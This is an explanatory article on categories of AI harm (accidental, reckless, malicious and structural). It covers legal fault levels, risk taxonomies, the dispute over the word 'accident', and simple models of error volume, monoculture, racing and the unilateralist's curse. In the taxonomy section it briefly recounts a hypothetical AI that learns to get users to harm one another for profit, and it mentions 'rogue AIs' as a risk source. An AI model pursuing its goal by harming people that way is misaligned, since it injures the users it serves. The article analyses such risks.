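# Accidental, malicious and reckless use of AI, and social disruption from the speed and scale of change

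## What counts as accidental, malicious and reckless use of AI, and as social disruption

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm when a well-meant use goes wrong, when a criminal uses it against a victim, or when a company releases a product knowing that it poses a serious, unjustified risk. It can also do harm while working as its makers hoped, if it spreads through workplaces, public offices and politics faster than people and rules can adjust. Writers on AI risk have names for each of these, but they draw the lines between them in different places and disagree on the meaning of "accident", one of the most common names.

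Most of the debate concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, from summarising a contract to writing a computer program. A chess program, by contrast, is narrow AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes how developers make general-purpose systems. They feed a large network of simple computing units enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and a training algorithm adjusts the connections between the units when the network makes mistakes. Because nobody writes the rules by hand, even the developers often cannot predict how a finished model will behave, which matters when someone later asks what they should have foreseen.

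An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Developers build one by connecting a general-purpose model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a file system. An agent may send a bad email before its user has a chance to notice the problem, whereas a chatbot that only drafts the email leaves the user time to check it.

Harmful use is the broadest term and covers any use of AI that causes harm, whatever the people involved knew or wanted. The narrower categories depend on what they knew and wanted, and criminal law has well-developed terms for this.

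### The legal ladder of fault

The usual American scheme for classifying mental states comes from section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Code in 1962 as a draft statute for legislatures to adopt. Antill (2022), in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes its scheme as now dominant in American criminal law. According to Open Casebook's teaching text *MPC culpability definitions*, the Code recommends that legislatures replace words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined mental states.

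A person acts purposely when they consciously aim to cause a result, and knowingly when they are aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not they want it. LawShelf, which offers online law courses, gives the example of Wilma, who bombs a plane to kill Fred and Betty. All hundred people on board die, so she has killed Fred and Betty purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly.

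Recklessness is a lower level of fault than intent. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and in doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. A negligent person runs the same kind of risk without noticing it, when a reasonable person would have noticed.

Whether an act is reckless depends largely on whether its risk is unjustifiable. A surgeon who operates on a failing heart knows the patient may die, but nobody calls the surgeon reckless, because the operation is worth the risk. To show that an AI company was reckless, one must show that it knew its product might do harm, that the risk was substantial, and that the benefits did not justify it. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether the risk was substantial or justified.

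These levels of culpability also apply only to people and, where relevant, to corporations and associations, not to software. When an AI system does something harmful, its builders, buyers and users are each judged by what they had in mind, and their levels of culpability may differ. For example, a thief may use a product that the vendor released recklessly and that a bank installed negligently.

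These rungs give the three kinds of harmful use. Malicious use, or misuse, is the use of AI by someone who intends harm or crime. Reckless use is building, releasing or using AI while aware of a serious and unjustified risk, without intending the harm. It takes in the person who is practically certain of an unwanted side effect, since subsection 5 of the Code lets knowledge count wherever recklessness would be enough. An accident is harm that nobody intended, which comes about because a system or its users behaved in an unplanned way. Accidents can be blameless, or they can result from negligence, in the everyday sense of missing a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. (The Code has a stricter test for criminal negligence: the lapse must be a gross one.)

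### One wrong dose

Whether a harm counts as accidental, reckless or malicious depends heavily on the mental state of the person responsible. In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI tool to suggest doses of a blood thinner based on body weight. A patient's weight reaches the tool in pounds, but the tool treats the figure as kilograms. The patient, who weighs 70 kilograms, gets a dose meant for someone who weighs 154 kilograms and bleeds to death.

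The same tool, error and death can fall into different categories. The death is a blameless accident if the hospital had tested the tool for months and the maker of the ward's scales changed the units in an overnight update without telling anyone. It is a negligent accident if nobody at the hospital had ever asked which unit the scales used, a question any competent pharmacist would have raised. The launch was reckless if a pharmacist had emailed the director during the trial to say that the tool mixed up units for about one patient in 500, and the director read the email, worked out that a repair would delay the launch by a month, and launched anyway. A nurse acted maliciously if he spotted the fault, waited until a man he hated was admitted, and then entered the order.

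The risk of a mix-up is one in 500 for any one patient, but if the tool doses 5,000 patients, the director should expect about ten mix-ups. If the errors are independent, the chance of none is roughly one in 22,000 (0.998 to the power of 5,000). The director is reckless about any single patient, but it is "practically certain", in the Code's wording, that somebody will get a wrong dose. A jury might be reluctant to call this knowledge when the director could not have named a victim, but the same arithmetic applies to any software that makes rare errors across a very large number of uses.

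The patient's chart shows a wrong dose in all four versions, so an investigator needs the test records, the email and the nurse's history with the patient to tell them apart. Even a complete count of wrong doses would not show which resulted from negligence and which from recklessness.

A count of incidents also misses recklessness that happens to hurt nobody. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies research on industrial disasters to AI, uses a distinction from systems safety between accidents and hazards. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident but has not yet done so. The director created a hazard on the morning of the launch. If a long run of luck had prevented an accident, the hazard would not have appeared in the incident figures, but the decision would have been no better.

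### The last step in the causal chain

The best-known objection to thinking about AI risk in terms of individuals and their states of mind comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system misbehaves. Remedies then focus on that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous tools, punishment for culprits and better engineering. But they argued that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. After an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set it off.

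Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railways in 1914. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis among largely defensive states into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example shows what a structural cause would look like but is little evidence of how common such causes are.

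One half of the argument concerns AI's effect on structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings in which people act. If AI helped a state find an enemy's hidden missiles and submarines, the enemy might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the war that followed could be fought without any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were unsure how plausible this was. They also counted more ordinary harms as effects on structure, such as monopoly, the erosion of privacy and the displacement of workers.

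The other half is the effect of structure on AI. Competition, career worries and weak regulation push people towards risky choices, and the resulting harm then looks like a plain accident. Their example is Uber's fatal self-driving car crash of 2018, before which engineers worried about rivals and a new chief executive had switched off the emergency brake. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) extends this half of the argument to the companies that build AI. Barkett and colleagues argue that, however capable the AI becomes, these companies face the same organisational dynamics that preceded the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. All three cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often the same habits cause no disaster. "Normalization of deviance" means that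 people get used to breaking their own safety rules because nothing bad has happened yet. This exposes a weakness in the legal ladder. A director who ignores a warning is reckless, but a successor who inherits the tool, and staff who long ago stopped mentioning the units problem, may be only negligent, even though the risk to patients is the same.

The hospital case also illustrates the structural test. Suppose the director had refused to launch, and the board, watching a rival hospital win patients with a similar tool, had appointed someone more willing. Then the director's refusal would have changed nothing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Dafoe, uses this test to define structural risks. They are harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that would not have been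 prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) or one system's safety controls.

The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than as a separate category. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. This usage seems safer, because we can say that the board's pressure helps explain the director's choice and still call the choice reckless.

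### Social disruption

Social disruption occurs when work, institutions or politics change faster than people and rules can adjust, and harm results. It can happen without accident, recklessness or malice. Even if the dosing tool never made a mistake, most hospitals could adopt it within two years, and most of those could sensibly stop hiring junior pharmacists to do the same work. When the senior pharmacists retired fifteen years later, nobody would have the experience to replace them. If the tool had taken forty years to spread, medical schools and regulators would have had time to create another route into the profession.

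The harm in that story depends on capability, diffusion and adaptation, which are easily confused. Capability is what an AI system can do. Diffusion is the spread of the technology into use. Adaptation is the change in laws, habits, defences and institutions that reduces the harm from a given level of capability. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that the social impact of a given level of capability also depends on where people deploy the systems, how they use them and how others respond. The tool did not improve during the fifteen years, so it is at least coherent to claim that disruption would continue if AI stopped getting better. Nobody has been able to observe this directly, because capabilities have risen steeply through 2026.

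Social disruption overlaps with structural risk, but the two are not the same. A first strike by a frightened nuclear power would be a structural harm but not social disruption, because it wouldn't be a failure to adjust to new working practices. Disruption can also be reckless, as when a firm foresees serious damage to a town or a profession and goes ahead without good reason.

### Where the main classifications put recklessness and disruption

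Researchers have produced many lists of AI risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a project based at MIT, collects 74 documents containing 1,725 risks and codes each risk by the entity that causes it, intent, timing and type of harm. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of risks to whole societies, sorts them by accountability. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The table compares these schemes with those of Shah and colleagues and of Bengio and colleagues.

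| Classification | Sorts by | Where recklessness goes | Where disruption goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | Who created the AI, and what they expected and intended | Type 4, "willful indifference" | Mainly Type 1, diffusion of responsibility |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Source of the risk | A passage under malicious use | AI race, which includes mass unemployment |
| Slattery and colleagues | Entity, intent and timing, plus seven domains of harm | No code of its own | Socioeconomic and environmental harm |
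| Shah and colleagues | Which actor, if any, has bad intent, the AI included | No area of its own; the wrong dose is a "mistake" | Structural risks |
| Bengio and colleagues | Mechanism of harm | No category of its own; the wrong dose is a "malfunction" | Systemic risks, which include effects on jobs |

Only Critch and Russell have a separate category for something close to recklessness. They sort harms into six types using a series of questions. A harm is Type 1 if no unified group is accountable for creating the technology. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and briefly wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market. If one group is accountable, the harm is Type 2 (bigger than expected) when the group did not expect a major impact on society, and Type 3 (worse than expected) when it expected a major impact but not a substantial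 risk. Type 4 covers harm that the creators foresaw but did not intend. Harm they intended is Type 5 if they are criminals and Type 6 if they are states.

In the Type 4 story, an invented company's automated testing learns to attract users by getting them to cause problems for one another. Employees complain, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy, and an outside audit finds nothing because nobody can interpret the system. This is recognisably reckless, but none of the questions is whether the risk was justified, or whether creators who foresaw no harm should have foreseen it. An AI creator who knowingly took a justified risk, like the surgeon, would therefore fall under Type 4 with a company that knows and does not care, while negligent and blameless creators would both fall under Types 2 and 3. The questions also cover only creators, so they do not apply to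 a hospital that merely bought its tool.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat recklessness as something that worsens the risk of malicious use. They imagine a research team that publishes an AI system with biological capabilities in the hope of saving lives, but also makes it available to anyone who wants a weapon. They point out that if many teams have such a system, the least cautious team determines whether it is released. They place negligence under a separate category, organisational risks, and use the *Challenger* disaster as the example.

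Slattery and colleagues found that the documents in their repository attributed 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, with the rest arising from interaction or left unclear. Intentional and unintentional causes each accounted for 35%. About 62% of the risks arise after deployment and 13% before. These are shares of entries in other people's lists, so they reflect which risks authors thought worth writing down. The repository has no data on how likely or severe the risks are, and its makers have not yet tested whether outsiders would code them the same way. It also defines intent more broadly than the law does. A risk counts as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so a side effect that a company foresaw and regretted can receive the same code as a poisoning.

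### The dispute over the word "accident"

If most schemes have no category for recklessness, they tend to class reckless harm as an "accident" or a synonym. Whether it belongs there depends on the definition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential early research agenda, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour from machine learning systems, regardless of how careful anyone had been. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as happening despite good intentions and reasonable safety practices. Its examples include Mariner 1, an 80-million-dollar spacecraft lost because of a missing hyphen in its guidance code. The reckless director's wrong dose is an accident only by the 2016 definition.

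The AI researcher David Krueger objected to the word "accident" in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), which is about existential risk ("x-risk"), the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He argued that "accident" suggests something nobody could have predicted, and so absolves developers who should have known better and in some cases did. He also objected to "misuse" because it suggests a villain. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he wrote, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some chance of it for a large personal benefit. He expected reckless and negligent deployment by default, as with any unregulated technology that can harm outsiders.

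Several readers replied that calling something an accident does not imply that nobody is to blame. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was the word that sounded like an excuse, because it implies that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, cited the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which assigned plenty of blame despite having "accident" in its name. On the other side, Olivier Coutu reported that road-safety specialists have been dropping "accident" because it suggests that no one is at fault. Nobody in the exchange had data on how readers interpret the word. The examples show that people can call something an accident and still blame someone for it, though the road-safety case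 suggests that the word can soften the blame.

Krueger later narrowed the claim, explaining that he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as a pair that covers everything. Byrnes agreed, and gave the example of two countries that each tell a very powerful AI to win a war, after which the crossfire kills everyone. Both systems did what their owners wanted, and the owners need not have been malicious, so the result is neither an accident nor misuse in any ordinary sense. Krueger also worried that talk of accidents leads people to think that developers need only be more careful, when the incentives push them to be less so. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make the same argument, which applies whether or not one keeps the word "accident".

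The simplest solution is to use "accident" only to mean that nobody intended the harm, and to deal with blame separately. Seb Farquhar came close to this in the same exchange by placing negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse. Another reader proposed replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who hear about "recklessness risk" will not feel reckless and will conclude that the warning is for somebody else. This is a good objection to using the term as a slogan, but a weaker one to the legal concept, where recklessness depends on what a person knew and did about a risk. A dated email can be better evidence of that than the person's own sense of having been careful.

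## Models of how accidents, malice and recklessness turn into large harm

A court might find the hospital director reckless because of the pharmacist's email, but that would not explain how mistakes like the director's could hurt people across a whole country. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms by which small errors, a few criminals or a handful of hurried companies could do damage on that scale. Many of these proposals are mathematical models simple enough to check with a calculator.

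A model of this kind can show that the harm follows from its assumptions, but not how large the harm is, because that depends on quantities nobody has measured well, such as the share of people who would use AI to attack strangers. For this reason, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) refers to "risk pathway" models, which trace the steps from a hazard to an injury without trying to quantify the risk.

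### Errors multiplied by volume

The simplest model of accidents is the error rate times the number of actions, the same calculation that gave the hospital's ten expected mix-ups. A system that gets one action in 10,000 wrong and takes a million actions a day will make about 100 errors a day. If its developers make it ten times more reliable, and this attracts so many customers that it takes 100 million actions a day, it will make about 1,000 errors a day. Total errors rise tenfold because use grew faster than reliability.

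This sum leaves out the errors made by whatever the AI replaced. If clerks used to handle the same 100 million cases and got one in 1,000 wrong, they made 100,000 errors a day, and the switch to AI has prevented 99% of them. The sum also counts a misspelt name the same as a fatal dose, and it doesn't account for errors that somebody catches in time.

The average also doesn't show whether errors bunch together. If the 100 daily errors are independent of one another, the count will usually stay between about 80 and 120, and the company can hire enough people to fix them. If instead a shared fault makes all million actions fail on one day in 10,000, and none fail on other days, the average is still 100 a day, but the company typically sees nothing wrong for decades and then has a million failures in one day. Theories of large accidents mostly try to explain why failures bunch together like this.

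### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he argued that disasters are unavoidable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect one another in ways the operators can't see or predict. Tight coupling means that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted in Maas 2018, *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*), so trouble in one part passes straight to the next.

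A hypothetical online shop shows why Perrow thought such accidents required both interactions that are hard to foresee and too little time to intervene. One AI agent orders stock and another sets prices. A supplier's website lists boxes of twelve as single items, so the ordering agent buys twelve times too much. The pricing agent detects the excess stock and cuts the price, a competitor's agent matches the cut, and the shop's agent cuts again. By the time the manager arrives at nine, the shop has sold thousands of kettles below cost. She could not easily have foreseen this, because a system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might interfere with each other, and many more groups of three. But if large orders had been held overnight for approval, she would have had time to notice the mistake even though she hadn't foreseen it.

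Barkett and colleagues trace this line of thought to Robert Merton, who observed in 1936 that purposeful social action always has unanticipated consequences. They consider Perrow's conclusion the sharpest in the tradition because he held that catastrophe was built into the architecture of such systems. *Unsafe at any AUC* explains that, on this view, a failure is something the system could always do. The designers would probably have designed it out if they had foreseen it.

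Maas, a legal scholar, argues that many AI systems are more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, because their workings are opaque and they often act too fast for a human supervisor to step in. Operators of older technologies could learn from near misses, but with some AI systems it may be unclear what would count as one. Extra safety features can increase the risk, since each monitor or automatic cut-off is another part that can fail unnoticed or react unexpectedly. They can also make people too trusting. Maas cites the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, when operators approved the system's mistaken requests.

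Maas allows for exceptions. A biased sentencing algorithm may do serious harm, but courts are slow enough that somebody has time to examine its output. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety, and even competitors may share lessons. Neither protection exists on a battlefield, where speed is an advantage and opponents try to fool each other's systems. Maas wrote before companies began to give AI agents direct control of email accounts and software. His exception for slow decisions covers fewer cases whenever an organisation removes the person who used to approve them.

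Perrow's critics pointed to organisations that seemed to be exceptions to his rule. Roberts and colleagues at Berkeley began studying them in the mid-1980s, as she recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) drew on field research in air traffic control, on nuclear aircraft carriers and at a Californian electricity company. All three ran hazardous, complex and tightly coupled technology, and all were far more reliable than theories of organisation implied. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) attributed this kind of success to "collective mindfulness", the staff's constant, shared attention to how the work is going.

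The dispute between Perrow and the Berkeley group is hard to settle because Perrow started from disasters and the Berkeley group from successes, so neither had a fair sample. Perrow also gave no rate for the accidents he called inevitable, so even thirty good years on an aircraft carrier do not refute him. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticized both camps. For AI, much depends on whether Maas is right about near misses. A deck crew can be mindful of danger because they can see a plane come in too low. AI operators will find this much harder if their system's near misses leave no visible trace.

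### When everyone relies on the same model

Failures also cluster when many people use the same system. Farmers who all plant one variety of wheat may lose everything to one disease, and writers on algorithms use the farming term "monoculture" for the same danger. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can do harm even without a shared failure of this kind.

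In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter or buy a ranking from the only vendor, whose algorithm is more accurate than any recruiter. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining name on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm, better than the recruiters, that both firms will rationally buy even though they would make better hires on average if neither did. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either is still better, on average, than the second name on the same list. The second is that the firm choosing second does better when the firm ahead of it ranks less accurately.

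Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, one excellent and two useless. A recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 65% of the time, second 20% and last 15%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on the same list, so one of them hires her 85% of the time. If both use recruiters, who rank the applicants independently, the firm that chooses first hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm hires her 70% of the time (60% because its recruiter ranked her first, and another 10% because the only person he preferred has already been hired). One of the firms therefore hires her 88% of the time.

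Each firm still buys the algorithm. Buying it raises a firm's own chance of getting her from 44% to 47.5% if the competitor uses a recruiter, and from 42.25% to 42.5% if the competitor already has the algorithm. Both firms end up with a 42.5% chance, when they would have had 44% if both had used recruiters.

That loss is small, and Raghavan has since argued that such losses usually are small. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that the case for variety assumes independent errors, whereas human recruiters share many biases, such as favoring good-looking applicants. A single algorithm can also average many separate assessments. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, an algorithm that did this hired slightly better people than separate algorithms did, and clearly better people than an ordinary shared algorithm did. They also report that if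 firms are free to choose their methods, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reaches a similarly reassuring conclusion about the hiring markets it models.

Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously the objection that a monoculture may stop exploring. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate's profile, a shared platform may stop showing it to anyone, and nobody finds out that the candidate was good. In their simulations, people divided into separate groups identified the better of two options more often than people who all shared the same information.

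These replies concern the average quality of hiring in normal times. They are much less reassuring about a million copies of an agent all misreading the same instruction at about the same time. For failures like that, the important question is how similar the errors of different AI models are, which researchers have begun to measure.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a large multiple-choice test. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The paper also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at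 random, used it to rank applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% (0.75^20) if the rankings had been independent. Hedden and Raghavan note, though, that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one either way.

Under a standard formula, N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies got 67.6% of questions right, slightly fewer than one copy alone.

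Using several vendors may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions. Some correlation is expected even between perfect forecasters. If two of them each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both miss by the same amount. Still, these results count against Maas's suggestion that regulators should promote a variety of AI designs, since a variety of vendors, at least, may add little independence.

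### One attacker among many users

One malicious person can be enough to cause large harm, without a chain of failures. If each of n people has a probability p of using a tool for an attack, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This chance rises as more people get access, even if the tool becomes no more capable. Suppose 1,000 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance of attacking within a year. The chance of at least one attack is about 63%. With the same tool, it would be under 10% for 100 people, and an attack would be nearly certain for 10,000.

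This result depends heavily on the assumption that people act independently. Their choices often share a cause, most obviously whether the tool works as a weapon at all. Suppose there is an even chance that it does. If it works, each person has a 0.2% chance of attacking, and if it doesn't, nobody can. The average is still 0.1% per person, but the chance of at least one attack falls to 43%, while a year with any attacks has 2.3 on average instead of 1.6. The simple formula therefore overstates the chance of an attack and understates how bad a year with attacks would be.

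A larger weakness is that nobody knows p, the chance that any one person with access carries out a successful attack. Among 1,000 people, the chance of at least one such attack is 63% if p is one in 1,000, but 0.1% if p is one in a million. The value of p probably changes as access widens, since the first users may be scientists vetted by their employer and later users may be anyone with a credit card. It also depends on defences, because an attacker has to succeed as well as intend harm. If defences stop nine attempts in ten, the 63% falls to under 10%, and it would take 10,000 users to restore it.

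### Whether wider access helps attackers or defenders

Defenders can use AI too. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, imagines a typical social media argument in which one person warns that a single madman with AI could make a bioweapon and another replies that they will ask their own AI for a vaccine. Tabarrok uses the long-run record of deaths in conflict to argue that the balance between attack and defence has rarely shifted much. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths don't measure the balance, because two countries that could destroy each other overnight may go decades without killing anyone.

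Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both get stronger. One of their models covers "zero days", software flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. In a system with N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender independently finds D. The defender misses a share (N − D)/N of the flaws, so the attacker holds A × (N − D)/N zero days on average, as long as neither side's effort exceeds N.

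If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has an average of 9 zero days, which are flaws the defender hasn't found. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. The number falls back to 9 when each finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100. Equal improvements therefore help the attacker at first, then help the defender once the defender has found most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of land invasion, where the gaps in a line of troops close as the line becomes denser.

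The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every point of attack, and they thought missile defence probably could not do this. Suppose an attacker fires 10 missiles at a ship, which sends two interceptors against each. If each interceptor works half the time, 2.5 missiles get through on average. With 100 missiles and 200 interceptors, 25 get through. The ship cannot solve this by firing ever more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

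Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that no new flaws appear in the meantime and that a flaw stops mattering once the defender has found it. In practice, programmers add flaws every day, and many users are slow to install fixes. However, the similarity between models that makes accidents worse could make software safer. If the attacker and defender use the same AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and if both find the same 50, the attacker has no zero days.

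They thought the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding was ambiguous, and expected defence to win in the long run only if the tools find most flaws faster than new ones appear. They left attacks with pathogens to future work. The model therefore gives a reason to believe what the optimist in Tabarrok's imagined argument says about software, but does not yet support the promise of a vaccine.

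### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models why reckless companies might go ahead with AI they know is dangerous. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

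A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a competitor's place is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ on average. But its own AI is now more dangerous by ε, which matters only if it would have won anyway, so it also loses ε/n on average. Teams keep reducing safety until the gain and loss are equal, at s = μ/(en), where the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, they stay at complete safety.

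When two teams are bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives an even chance of disaster. If both chose complete safety, each would be just as likely to win as before, with no risk of disaster. Both would prefer that outcome, but neither can bring it about alone, because a team that becomes more careful by itself mainly raises the other's chance of winning.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks to compensate. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s × (1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile only when s is above Δ/e, so a leader with a narrow lead has to be reckless to stay ahead.

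The chances of disaster below follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with μ set at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity reduces the risk in every case. More teams usually increase it, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team taking chances. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when teams know least about capability. They add that secrecy can damage the trust that lowers enmity, but their finding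 still complicates the case for AI companies being open about their progress.

The percentages can't be used as forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or e for a real company. The model also assumes that more safety always means less speed. Comments in a forum discussion, *AI Arms Race*, included the objection that systems need a certain amount of safety to work in the real world at all, and a suggestion to add a government regulator. If customers reject unreliable products, or a regulator punishes risky ones, much of the reward for skimping on safety disappears. Armstrong and colleagues also mention that teams might have different enmities and only vague information. Even with these limits, the model illustrates how companies can all see a danger, all dislike it and still take the risk.

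### The unilateralist's curse

The teams in the race model agree about how dangerous their work is, but real developers often disagree, and this can cause harm even among people who aren't competing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of altruists who can each take a step that affects everybody. If each acts on their own judgement, the group will take the step more often than it should. The least cautious research team in Hendrycks and colleagues' example is one case. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, lists others, including leaks about weapons technology and the introduction of rabbits to Australia.

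Suppose that releasing an AI model would be harmful, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Five laboratories independently estimate this value, and each releases the model if its estimate is above zero. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single laboratory would mistakenly release the model 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%, and with twenty laboratories it is 97%. The formula is the same as the one for malicious attackers, although these laboratories all mean well.

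Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem in auctions. The winning bidder often pays too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding lower, and a sensible laboratory can similarly require a higher estimate before releasing a model. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that the curse affects people who forget they can be wrong, rather than groups as such. In the example, if each laboratory waited for an estimate above +1, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 58% to 11%. A good model, with a true value of +1, would still be released 97% of the time, since only one of the five laboratories has to approve it.

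Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone. A majority vote among the five laboratories would do better still in this example, with a 3% chance of releasing the harmful model and a 97% chance of releasing the good one. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* instead defends acting alone. The strength of each position depends partly on what people are likely to release. If most new projects are good and the bad ones do little damage, waiting for agreement will do more harm than good. But one irreversible disaster could outweigh many small gains.

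The curse also complicates blame. A laboratory that releases a harmful model after an honest miscalculation may be neither malicious nor reckless. But if it knew that four others had studied the same model and refused to release it, it had strong evidence of a serious risk, and having disagreed with them is a weaker defence than ignorance of the risk would be.

All these figures again assume independent errors. If the five laboratories asked the same AI model to estimate the danger, they would tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, the chance of a harmful release would be 16% whether they acted alone or took a vote, so the curse would disappear but a vote would be no safer than a single laboratory's judgement.

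## Arguments that fast, widespread change can disrupt society even if AI stops improving

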